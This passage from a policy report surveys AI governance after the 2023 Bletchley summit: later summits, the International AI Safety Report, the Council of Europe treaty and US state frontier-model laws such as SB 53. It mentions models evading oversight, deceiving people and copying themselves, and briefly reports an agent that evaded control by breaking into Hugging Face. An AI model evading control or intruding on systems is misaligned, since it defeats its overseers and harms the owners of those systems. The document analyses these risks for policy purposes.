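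The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) describes a voluntary testing agreement with fewer participants than the Declaration. The participants were ten countries, the EU and leading developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. China, which had signed the Declaration the day before, is not listed, nor are India, Brazil or Kenya. The tests were to cover national security, public safety and capabilities that could cause "significant societal harms", so in principle an evaluator could have tested a model for discrimination. The Chair's Summary likewise gives the institute a remit that ranges from bias and misinformation to loss of control.

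| Concern | Where the official papers raise it | What the summit gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse of a model | Scope note, discussion paper, Roundtable 1, Declaration | Testing, the institute, the scientific report |
| A model escaping human control | Scope note, discussion paper, Roundtable 3, Declaration | Testing, the institute, the scientific report |
| People handing over decisions | Discussion paper, Roundtable 3 | Nothing of its own |
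| Bias and discrimination | Scope note, discussion paper, Declaration, Chair's Summary | A place in the institute's remit, otherwise left to other bodies |
| Loss of work | Scope note, discussion paper | Left to other bodies |
| Concentration of power | Discussion paper, Roundtable 8, Chair's Summary | Discussion only |
| One error shared by many organisations | None | Nothing |

One project funded at the summit did not focus on frontier AI. Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and others announced an £80 million programme to support responsible AI with innovators and institutions in Africa. Its goal, spreading AI's benefits, also appears in the Declaration.

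The people most worried about rogue models did not get everything they wanted either. Participants in Roundtable 3 discussed restricting or possibly even pausing some frontier development. Other participants suggested making companies' voluntary commitments legally binding, or requiring developers to prove a model safe before releasing it. The Chair's Summary lists the last two among "more ambitious policies" for later meetings, alongside protecting elections and shielding people from harm more equally. In *On the UK Summit*, a blogger who takes existential risk seriously complained that the Declaration neglected it, though he still counted the summit a success. Bletchley mostly added capacity to study and test for frontier risks, which gave them a real advantage over the other harms but fell far short of legislation.

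### The objections

On the Monday before the summit, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners protested in an open letter to Sunak. Connected by Data, a British campaign group, coordinated the letter with the Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group. The signatories, who included Amnesty International and the American union federation AFL-CIO, objected that the government had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI, according to Cantwell-Corn's report for Connected by Data, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*. They called the summit "overly focused on speculation" about remote existential risks from AI systems, and said the makers of those systems also wanted to shape the rules. Their examples of present harm included being "fired from your job by algorithm" and unfair profiling by lenders based on identity or postcode.

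The letter contains two complaints, one about the subjects covered and one about who took part. They are connected, because a union official at the summit would probably have talked about work. The letter came out before anyone had seen the Declaration or the roundtable summaries, so it is better evidence of the government's plans than of the summit's results.

A second letter, the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023), came from summit attendees. It has twelve signatories, seven organisations and five individuals, though Scientific American's *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?* attributes it to 11 organisations. The signatories argued that a decade of evidence already justified enforcing existing laws and adding new ones, and that a society without institutions able to handle today's problems would be poorly prepared for future ones.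 They also warned against treating AI safety as a "purely scientific endeavor to be studied in lab settings", but did not ask governments to ignore frontier AI.

That last point applies to the testing agreement, since testing a model before release reveals little about how much people will come to depend on it. An academic quoted by the University of Oxford before the summit similarly argued that researchers had already developed remedies for the risks of existing AI, and that frontier AI should not become an excuse for failing to use them. If that is right, governments spent the summit commissioning research on problems they did not understand while legislation was still needed for the problems of existing AI, which they did.

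Amba Kak, who runs the AI Now Institute in New York, spoke at the second day's smaller meeting with political leaders and executives (Kak, 2023, *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*). She told them that a handful of companies were gaining too much control over the economy and social institutions, because ever larger models need chips, cloud services and data that few firms have. She also doubted the new testing agreement, which applied to the next generation of models, and asked what would happen to systems already on the market whose effects on work and privacy were already known.

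Kak came closer to describing correlated error than any of the official papers. She noted that the heads of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Bank of England had raised concerns about "single points of failure", which she called systemic risks to the financial order, using "systemic risk" in its general sense. A single point of failure need not produce a correlated error. If ten banks share a cloud provider and it goes down, all ten notice at once, but if they share a model that makes the same bad judgement at each bank, the error could go unnoticed for years. Both problems come from many institutions depending on one supplier, so a regulator that mapped this dependence would have begun to address both.

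The agenda drew complaints from the right as well as the left. In *The AI Safety Summit was undermined by sci-fi catastrophism*, an article for the website ConservativeHome, Kuszynski (2023) argued that frontier threats took attention away from unemployment and inequality, and that existential risk was a subject for philosophers. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023), a commentary on international cooperation, attributed the shift in focus towards catastrophic risk since ChatGPT partly to the influence of US technology companies. It still called their involvement useful, because rules are unlikely to work without their support.

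### The replies

The Chair's Summary records that participants disagreed about priorities, but it notes that addressing frontier risks is "not mutually exclusive" with addressing existing harms. It adds that many participants wanted governments to treat current harms with the same energy and urgency as frontier risks. A country can do both, for example by regulating hiring software and testing frontier models in the same year. The summit itself, however, gave more weight to frontier risks. Only one of its four risk roundtables dealt with societal harm, and its main agreements were about frontier models. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Bloomberg he thought almost everyone accepted the need to do both and the argument was about "degree".

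Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had called for a pause in building more powerful models, went further, telling Bloomberg that the debate was "starting to melt away". In his view, people worried about loss of control had realised that they needed those worried about immediate harms as allies, since both wanted safety standards. He was describing a political calculation, and could speak only for his own side of the alliance. The letter from the attending critics partly supports his view, since one signatory was the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks. But most of the other signatories were still objecting to the summit's priorities on the day he spoke.

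Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London and had criticised the focus on existential risk, was "pleasantly surprised" that the Declaration covered a much broader range of risks than he had expected, according to The Oxford Scientist's *The UK AI Safety Summit brings consensus on risks*. Because he had been a critic, his reaction is good evidence that the Declaration was broader than the scope note. The same article quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who works on existential risk at Cambridge, saying that attention to frontier models "must not detract" from work on fairness, accountability and privacy. Neither man claimed that governments had yet done that work.

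### What became of the other processes

The government's case for leaving most harms to other bodies depends on those bodies' results. The most substantial is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, the first binding international treaty on AI. Negotiations had begun before the summit, and ministers adopted the text in May 2024. Its explanatory report lists the Bletchley Declaration among the statements that inspired the negotiators (Council of Europe, 2024). On this evidence, the summit did not stop work on discrimination and democracy, and may have helped it a little.

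The treaty is not in force, however. According to the Council of Europe, it needs five ratifications, including at least three from the Council's member states. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories in October 2026 but only one ratification, by the EU in May. The EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, so its ratification does not count toward the required three.

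Britain signed the Council of Europe's AI treaty in September 2024. The Ministry of Justice told the press that ratification would strengthen existing laws, and Law Gazette gave the example of better protection against AI that uses biased data and produces unfair outcomes. In June 2026 Lord Clement-Jones asked in the House of Lords when Britain would ratify the treaty. The minister gave no date, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and stressed that the treaty creates no new human rights obligations and leaves countries free to regulate sector by sector. Almost three years after referring bias to the Council of Europe, among others, Britain had not committed to a timetable for ratification.

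Even in force, the treaty would cover only some of the harms mentioned in the scope note. According to its explanatory report, it does not expressly regulate "the economic and market aspects" of AI, which leaves out most of what people fear from mass automation. The Council of Europe's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* reports that the Council's parliamentary assembly adopted a resolution in October 2026 calling for protection of workers, but such resolutions do not bind governments.

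The treaty is weaker on delegation than its preparatory work. A 2021 committee paper had called for at least a mandatory right to human review of decisions that public bodies make with AI. In *Is There a Human Oversight Requirement in the AI Framework Convention?*, the legal scholar Daniele Amoroso finds no explicit duty of human oversight in the final text. Article 8 requires oversight, but Amoroso explains that this means supervision by institutions, such as audits and review boards, rather than by a person who can overrule a particular decision. He argues that states may still owe people human oversight under general human rights law.

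The missing right to request a review would have helped slightly to prevent accumulated delegation, because an agency that must review decisions on request has to keep some staff who understand them. But a citizen can only ask for a review of her own case, and no individual case shows that a ministry can no longer manage without its supplier.

The treaty also covers correlated error poorly. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a legal article with the same title as the treaty, lists the treaty's principles, which include non-discrimination, accountability, reliability and risk management. A lender could respect them all and still share a model with nine competitors. If the 50,000 people that model wrongly refuses are a random mix of borrowers, no group has suffered discrimination, and each lender's system may look reliable. The treaty's explanatory report says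 governments should consider effects "throughout the whole society", and it mentions decisions on creditworthiness. A government could read that as a reason to examine a whole market, but nothing requires it to.

The Hiroshima process produced its main result, a voluntary code of conduct, two days before the Bletchley summit began. Britain had assigned the wider harms to this process among others, but it too focused on frontier developers. The code's full title specifies that it is for organisations developing advanced AI systems. The code covers bias and threats to democratic values, and it lists the risk of a cascade, which it describes as a chain reaction that affects an entire city or field of activity. But the developer of a single model would have trouble seeing a correlated error, because the error happens in its customers' decisions.

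The OECD absorbed the Global Partnership on AI in 2024 and since 2025 has published companies' reports on how they apply the Hiroshima code. It also revised its AI principles in May 2024. Under the revised principles, people should be able to override, repair or safely switch off a system that causes undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. Like the definition of loss of control in the EU's Code of Practice, this helps only where people can switch the system off and manage without it.

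Britain set out its domestic approach in a white paper in March 2023, which gave existing regulators five principles, including fairness, but no new legal duties. Statewatch's *UK government's AI plans must uphold fundamental rights and democratic values* reports that thirty civil society groups had criticised the white paper and asked for stronger protection of rights. The government also proposed a central team to watch for risks that cross the boundaries between regulators, which could have suited agentless failures well. It planned to consult on a register of such risks in 2024, but lost office that July.

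The new Labour government instead promised binding rules for companies developing the most powerful models. It had introduced no such bill by the end of 2025, and in March 2026 the AI minister described a "proportionate" approach that supports growth and innovation (Narayan 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). Critics could cite the promised bill as a sign of narrowing, since it was to cover frontier models and not automated hiring or lending. But the government has postponed that bill and also delayed a human rights treaty, so it looks more reluctant to regulate AI at all than too afraid of rogue AI.

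Parliament did pass one law that bears directly on delegation, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. It allows organisations to make significant decisions about people by automated means alone in more circumstances than before. An organisation now needs less justification for leaving such a decision to a machine, though those affected keep the right to an explanation, to contest the decision and to have a person intervene.

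## How did later summits and the international scientific report change the list of risks?

Later summits changed the two-risk scope that Britain had set for Bletchley. South Korea, which co-chaired the next summit with Britain in May 2024, added innovation and inclusivity to safety. The summits in France in February 2025 and India in February 2026 gave more attention to investment and access to AI, and their closing texts no longer mentioned loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report*, the scientific assessment that governments commissioned at Bletchley, instead narrowed its list of risks. Its 2026 edition keeps loss of control but drops bias, privacy and several other harms that the 2025 edition covered.

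### Seoul adds two themes

In the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), the leaders of ten countries and the EU called safety, innovation and inclusivity "inter-related goals". A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed the AI Seoul Summit's longer *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), which covers loss of control in more detail than the Bletchley Declaration. Ministers recognised that a model able or inclined to evade human oversight could pose a "severe risk", the same label they gave to a model that helps someone build chemical or biological weapons. Their examples, all forms of active loss of control, were a model getting round safeguards, deceiving people and copying itself without permission. They also planned to identify thresholds beyond which a frontier model's risk would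 be severe, and hoped to have proposals ready for the summit in France.

Societal harms got longer but less specific treatment. The ministers wanted to share AI's benefits fairly, retrain workers, include vulnerable groups and limit AI's energy use. Neither Seoul text mentions bias or discrimination by name, although the Bletchley Declaration does.

The ministers also encouraged governments to use AI in administration, welfare, education and healthcare, including through "automated procedures", and supported its adoption in finance. In these areas, more and more decisions could be delegated to AI, and one model's error could reach many people. The statement lists meaningful human oversight among its principles but doesn't explain how a welfare office would take back decisions its staff had stopped making. A more promising passage suggests that evaluators of frontier models might consider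 "the broader system into which an AI model may be integrated" and how many people the model reaches. Evaluators who did so could find much that a laboratory test would miss.

The themes had multiplied since Bletchley, but China, one of the two leading AI powers, was no longer a signatory. It attended the ministers' meeting but did not join the agreements, as MLex (2024) reported.

### Paris turns to adoption

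France called its meeting the AI Action Summit. The French foreign ministry's *AI Action Summit* lists five themes: public service AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety came under trust, where the aim, according to Akin Gump's *France Hosts Third International AI Summit*, was to build trust on the basis of a scientific consensus about safety and security. The same summary says the aim for work was to promote uses of AI that improve productivity and well-being, which is a more positive framing than job losses.

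The Paris summit's closing statement does not mention loss of control or include the thresholds that ministers had promised in Seoul. Its priorities, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada, include narrowing digital divides, avoiding market concentration, improving labour markets and making AI sustainable. They also include AI that is "safe, secure and trustworthy", and the statement credits the earlier summits with advancing cooperation on safety. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* therefore slightly overstates the change when it concludes that the concept of AI safety "seems to have disappeared" from the official documents.

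Critics of Bletchley got some of what they had asked for. The signatories agreed to create a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs, and launched a platform for public interest AI. The newsletter article *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation* reports that governments also considered a separate statement on labour, which encouraged safeguards to share productivity gains fairly, protect workers' rights and prevent bias in hiring and management. Of all the summit texts, this statement came closest to addressing the complaint about being fired by an algorithm in the open letter to Rishi Sunak.

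Sixty-one countries and regional blocs signed the main statement, this time including China, but the United States and Britain declined. According to CSIS, the Americans reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that governments should put "pro-growth AI policies" ahead of safety. Britain wanted more clarity on global governance and more on the "harder questions" of national security, according to a government spokesperson quoted in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it hard to tell what in the text the government disagreed with. Britain did sign other agreements at the summit on sustainability and cybersecurity.

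People who worried about frontier models were disappointed. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity", and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, urged countries not to sign the declaration. A commentary published by eTrade for all described the summit as a success because it ended Bletchley's focus on risk and emphasized innovation and the public good.

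Researchers still discussed loss of control at the summit's side events, and CSIS found that many companies had kept their Seoul promise to publish safety frameworks, which explain how a developer will manage severe risks. None of these companies presented its framework at the summit, though, and several used it to show new products. President Macron announced more than €109 billion of investment in French AI, and days after the summit Britain's AI Safety Institute dropped the word "safety" from its name.

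### New Delhi leaves out risk altogether

The New Delhi Declaration (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026) has seven themes: access to AI resources, economic growth and social good, secure and trusted AI, science, social empowerment, human capital, and energy efficiency. It does not contain the words "risk" or "safety", or mention bias, discrimination or the concentration of power. The closest passage to a discussion of risk is about the importance of security in AI systems and of voluntary measures led by industry. Job losses are covered only indirectly, through voluntary principles on retraining and a "playbook" for developing the workforce.

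Ninety countries, including the United States, Britain and China, endorsed the text, as did the EU and a UN agricultural fund. No major AI power declined, probably because the text contained little to object to. The signatories mostly "take note of" or "recognize" voluntary initiatives, so a government that had refused the Paris statement could accept this one without changing any policy.

The omissions predate the summit. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) contains a revised draft, dated 10 February, that is almost identical to the final version. Diplomats had therefore largely settled the text before people raised loss of control in New Delhi the following week. *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports a complaint from Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute that risks "from child safety to national security risks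 to loss of control" came up in the corridors but not in the official outcome. Child safety involves no rogue model and has wide public sympathy, so its absence suggests that the drafters were avoiding the subject of risk in general.

At the summit, AI companies voluntarily committed to test their systems better in underrepresented languages and cultures, and to publish anonymised, aggregated findings on AI use so that governments could study its effects on jobs and skills. The usage data could help with structural harm, and perhaps with delegation if it shows which tasks people have stopped doing themselves. It would help less with correlated error, because each developer's totals may not show which applicants several lenders all reject.

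Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, raised the problem of dependence in his speech. He argued that every government, hospital and public institution running AI needs access to "the turn-on and turn-off button", because a foreign supplier might withdraw its service. Mistral sells an alternative to the American suppliers, so he had a commercial interest in saying this. His remedy addresses only part of the problem, because doctors who can't work without an American model may become just as dependent on a European one.

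India's electronics minister expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology over two years. Nolan reports that some policymakers thought the event continued a shift from governance to commerce that began in Paris, and that it often felt more like a trade fair than a diplomatic meeting.

| Summit | Loss of control in the closing texts | Societal harms in the closing texts | Notable absences |
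|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul, May 2024 | A severe risk, with thresholds to follow | Inclusion, retraining and energy use, but not bias | China |
| Paris, February 2025 | Not mentioned | Work, the environment and market concentration, with bias in hiring in a separate statement | United States and Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Not mentioned | Retraining, access and energy use, without reference to risk | None among the major AI powers |

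If rogue AI had been crowding out present harms, those harms should have received more attention once it left the agenda. They did receive a little more in Paris, but by New Delhi most of that gain was gone and attention had shifted to investment and adoption. This fits the view that the desire for growth competes for attention with every kind of AI risk. The summits are weak evidence about cause, though, because each had a different host, and a new American government hostile to regulation had taken office three weeks before Paris. Critics could also reply that Bletchley had done lasting damage by giving AI companies a seat beside heads of government, which they later used to talk about products.

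### A shorter list in the second scientific report

The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), by Yoshua Bengio and 95 other experts, came out shortly before the Paris summit. Bengio also chaired the second edition, published in February 2026. The contents pages of the two editions show how much the list of risks changed.

| Risk | January 2025 edition | February 2026 edition |
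|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Own section | Own section |
| Labour markets | Own section | Own section |
| Human autonomy | No section | Own section |
| Bias | Own section | No section |
| Market concentration and single points of failure | Own section | No section |
| Global divide in AI research and development | Own section | No section |
| Environment | Own section | No section |
| Privacy | Own section | No section |
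| Copyright | Own section | No section |

Both editions also cover misuse and unreliable systems. The 2025 edition classes six subjects as systemic risks, in the general sense of the term: labour markets, the research divide, market concentration and single points of failure, the environment, privacy, and copyright. They take up about 39 pages, against ten for loss of control. In the 2026 edition, the two remaining systemic risks take up twelve pages and loss of control eight. Page counts are a crude measure, but they show that the first edition did not concentrate on loss of control, which got fewer pages than the environment.

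Bengio and colleagues explain that they narrowed the second edition to "emerging risks", meaning risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They say policymakers most need a careful synthesis where scientific understanding is most limited, because they may have to act before there is enough evidence. They also say that other bodies, including the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, already assess AI's broader effects. They acknowledge in a footnote that the new scope leaves out issues "such as bias, environmental impacts, privacy, and copyright".

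The first reason works well enough for bias, which researchers have documented for years, although it awkwardly means that a harm can be dropped because the evidence for it is good. The reason works less well for single points of failure, which the footnote doesn't mention. The 2025 edition warned that if organisations in finance or healthcare all relied on a few general-purpose systems, a flaw in one system could make many of them fail at once. Apart from Amba Kak's speech at Bletchley, this was the closest the summit process had come to describing correlated error. Nobody knows how often such failures would happen or how bad they would be, and they become more likely as more firms build on the same frontier models. By the report's own test, they look like an emerging risk. India's technology minister wrote in his foreword that the 2026 edition reviews the "concentration of power", but it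 has no section on the subject.

The second reason depends on the UN panel. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 to assess the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI, a much wider remit than emerging risks. The panel must produce an annual summary report that doesn't prescribe policy. It will present the report at a new Global Dialogue on AI Governance, first planned for Geneva in July 2026. But the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members only in mid-February 2026, over American objections and after the second edition had come out. Bengio and colleagues therefore left bias, privacy and the rest to a body that had not yet begun work, much as Britain had left them to a treaty that governments were still negotiating. A single summary of all of AI's benefits and harms may also have little room for topics that took up 39 pages of the first edition.

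### What the second edition adds on delegation

The new section on human autonomy brings the list closer to covering accumulated delegation than any summit text did. Most of it is about individuals and whether they lose skills, accept wrong suggestions, grow attached to AI companions or form beliefs from flawed information. Bengio and colleagues note that tens of millions of people use companion apps, and that a small share of them show signs of greater loneliness and less social contact. They add that chatbots tend to give answers that match a user's stated preferences, which can make it harder for people to reach sound decisions of their own.

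Bengio and colleagues discuss the step from individuals to institutions under "evidence gaps". They report an argument that people with weaker decision-making skills could become unable to oversee AI in critical sectors. They add that small losses of autonomy could build up across the economy, politics and society until they cross some threshold, which is Kasirzadeh's accumulative mechanism in brief. They call these possibilities "highly speculative" and note that researchers have no good methods for detecting them. That is a fair description of the evidence, but an edition devoted to uncertain risks could have given this one more than a few sentences, since the case for loss of control also rests partly on theory and laboratory work.

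One suggested remedy is for employers to hold "reliance drills", which test whether staff depend too much on an AI system. Employers could also make people more accountable for decisions, or vary their tasks to keep them alert. If the US military had run a drill with a false cargo report, it might have learned that nobody was checking AI-written intelligence before a boarding party got ready. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that people often hand work to AI because it is convenient, so making them do without it loses some of the benefit. Elsewhere they note that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

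The 2026 edition also has a section on societal resilience, which the 2025 edition lacked. It covers ways to absorb and recover from shocks, such as strengthening critical infrastructure, detecting AI-generated content and building institutions that can respond to new threats. These measures help if a shared model suddenly fails. They help less if a ministry loses its expertise over ten years, because there may be no shock to respond to. Some measures could help in both cases, such as keeping enough trained staff to run a service by hand.

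### A critique from system safety

A week after the first edition appeared, Roel Dobbe's *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) criticised the report's whole approach. Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, works in system safety, the engineering tradition that Barrett and colleagues draw on. This tradition treats safety as a property of people, software and rules together.

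Dobbe called the 2025 edition's conclusions "quite comprehensive" and did not accuse it of ignoring present harms. He criticized it for treating safety mainly as a technical property of models and looking mainly for technical remedies. He thinks the field confuses safety with reliability. A reliable credit model can still shut people out of borrowing if ten lenders share it, and an unreliable model may do no harm if a competent person checks everything it produces. He also objected that the report lists risks without explaining who chose them, how, or what might be missing.

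On this view, adding more harms to the list would not be enough. A report could have chapters on bias, work and privacy and still miss an agentless failure, because its writers would look for a faulty model in each chapter. Dobbe noticed that the 2025 edition mentions system safety approaches near the start of its risk management chapter but not in its executive summary.

The second edition partly addresses Dobbe's concerns. The chapter that the first edition called "Technical approaches to risk management" is now "Risk management", and it opens with institutional problems as well as technical ones, including competition between developers and the information they keep from regulators. Bengio and colleagues also stress that tests before release often fail to predict what happens in use. They cite a study in which models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to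 make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, while scoring about as well as before on standard tests. Dobbe informally reviewed the edition, and Shalaleh Rismani, who had written with him on finding hazards in AI systems, was one of its core writers.

The edition also addresses part of his complaint about how the risks were chosen. It states a criterion, and Bengio mentions "extensive consultation" but doesn't explain which groups wanted which risks included or excluded.

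Dobbe's more radical claim is that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron, which the writers of a report on general-purpose AI could hardly accept. In system safety, engineers ask what a system is for, who operates it and what could go wrong in that setting. They can do this for a hospital's diagnostic service, but not for a model that millions of people use for unrelated things. The report's writers could reasonably answer that such analysis is the hospital's job, and that a survey of published research has to reflect what researchers have studied. They could add that some dangers depend heavily on the model. For example, better hospital procedures will not help if a model gives a novice usable instructions for a biological weapon. It is less clear that rogue behaviour is one of these dangers, because the experts who discussed the Hugging Face break-in blamed poor isolation and monitoring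 as much as the agent.

The second edition omits the first edition's section on single points of failure, which concern a whole system rather than one model. On this point, it is further from Dobbe than the first edition was.

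## Which harms do American frontier-model laws cover?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require developers of the most capable models to explain how they manage "catastrophic risk", which the laws define in almost the same words. The definition covers a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime while unsupervised, or evades control. It does not cover discrimination, job losses or an error that many organisations share. States can address those harms in other laws. Colorado passed one on discrimination in 2024, but replaced it with a weaker law before the original took effect.

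### From a vetoed bill to three similar laws

California's legislature made the first attempt at a frontier-model law in August 2024 with SB 1047. The bill, archived by AGORA as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and $100 million to train, along with some costly modified versions. It required developers to guard against "critical harm", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The term also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage caused by cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or by a lightly supervised model doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. Other harms to public safety and security counted if they were comparably severe.

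SB 1047 would have required developers, before training a model, to have a way to shut it down. They would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of it. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) keeps the computing threshold but drops the duty of reasonable care. Instead, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law also protects employees who raise concerns. A large developer that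 breaks the rules faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Legislators then replaced much of the act with text from California's law, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports. The amended law, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), also requires large developers to register with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

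Illinois followed in July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 (JURIST, *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks*, 2026). Its definition of catastrophic risk is "virtually identical" to those in the other two laws (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The main addition is a yearly independent audit, which appears in the version the state senate passed (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). The New York and Illinois laws both take effect on 1 January 2027.

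| | SB 1047 (California, vetoed) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | Above 10^26 operations, with heavier duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | As SB 53 | As SB 53 |
| Harms listed | Weapons of mass destruction, attacks on infrastructure, crimes by a lightly supervised model, comparable grave harms | Expert help with such weapons, cyberattacks and certain crimes by an unsupervised model, evading control | As SB 53 | As SB 53 |
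| Threshold | Mass casualties or, for attacks and crimes, $500 million in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident | As SB 53 | As SB 53 |
| Wording on loss of control | Behaviour "other than at the request of a user", or escape of the model's weights | "Evading the control of its frontier developer or user" | As SB 53 | As SB 53 |
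| Main duties | Reasonable care, ability to shut down, no release at unreasonable risk, yearly audit | Published framework and risk summaries, incident reports within 15 days | As SB 53, but reports within 72 hours, plus registration | As RAISE, plus a yearly audit from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty after a first violation | Never in force | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |

### A $2 billion error at 200 insurers

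Suppose 200 insurers use the same frontier model to settle claims. The model misreads a common exclusion clause, and each insurer pays out $10 million that it did not owe. Together they lose $2 billion, twice the threshold in SB 53, but this almost certainly would not qualify as a catastrophe under that law.

SB 53 counts intangible property, so money paid out by mistake probably qualifies, although a fall in the insurers' share prices does not. But the losses must come from a single incident, and the law doesn't define "incident". If each insurer's loss is a separate incident, each is 1% of the $1 billion threshold. If a faulty update reached all the insurers on the same day, a lawyer could argue that it was one incident, and losses at 101 of them would exceed the threshold.

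Even if that argument succeeded, the law would not cover the case, because the model must also have done one of the listed things. It did not carry out a cyberattack or help anyone build a weapon, and its mistake is not murder, assault, extortion or theft. It did not evade control either, since it was settling claims as the insurers had asked. The law also would not apply if the model wrongly refused valid claims and the policyholders lost the $2 billion, because a mistaken refusal is not theft. If the 200 firms were health insurers and one patient died at each after a mistaken refusal, the 200 deaths would exceed the threshold but still not fit the definition of catastrophic risk.

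The insurers would have had a slightly better case under SB 1047, the vetoed bill. The loss is four times the bill's threshold, and the bill's definition of critical harm did not require a single incident. Unlike SB 53, the bill also had a general category for other harms to public safety and security. That category might have covered the error if, for example, insurers had collapsed and left people without cover after a hurricane. A purely financial loss is harder to describe as that kind of harm, and courts often read a general category in light of the specific ones before it.

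Elsewhere, SB 53 requires developers to report incidents in which "loss of control" of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury, but it doesn't define the phrase. It could arguably include the passive form, as when hospital staff stop checking a diagnostic model and a patient is hurt, but the surrounding provisions suggest that legislators meant a model evading control. The duty to report also falls on the developer, which might never learn what happened at the hospital.

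These laws are also narrow in how they cover rogue models. SB 53 would have been hard to apply to the two 2026 incidents that opened this report. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the federal government", so it might not have covered the false report about the Chinese ship even if the boarding had led to a battle. OpenAI's agent did evade control when it broke into Hugging Face, but a developer must report such an escape only if somebody dies or is injured, or if the model deceives the developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

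California's Department of Technology must consider each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and its developers, but it is not required to reconsider the definition of catastrophic risk. New York's new office can recommend any change to the RAISE Act. Because it belongs to the department that supervises the state's insurers and banks, it is better placed than most regulators to notice if many of those firms depend on the same model, though the Act does not require it to check.

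### Newsom's objection to SB 1047

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, faulted the bill for ignoring whether a system operates in "high-risk environments", makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data. The bill would have applied strict standards to even a large model's basic functions. He also thought it could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

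Newsom's objection that SB 1047 ignored where a system is used is close to the critics' case against frontier-model laws, since even a modest credit-scoring program can shut people out of borrowing. But he agreed with the bill's author that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he later signed SB 53, which also ignores where a system is used. The two bills differed much more in the duties they set than in their scope, so the burden on developers may have mattered more to him than his veto message suggests.

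Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported SB 1047, unlike Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reports that the Chamber of Commerce was among the groups that asked for a veto. Newsom vetoed the bill, which covered catastrophic harm, but in the month before the veto he signed more than a dozen others on "specific, known risks posed by AI". He said the concerns behind that year's proposals included misinformation, online privacy, critical infrastructure and disruption in the workforce. SB 1047 drew a great deal of attention, but it didn't prevent California from passing laws on more immediate harms in 2024.

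### Colorado's retreat on discrimination

Colorado's AI Act was the most ambitious state law on algorithmic discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations in May 2024, a few months before Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Colorado based the law on how organisations use AI, as Newsom later said SB 1047 should have done. Developers and users of "high-risk" systems had to take care to avoid discrimination in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and health care. According to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by the privacy campaign group EPIC, organisations using these systems also had to run risk management programmes and assess the systems' effects.

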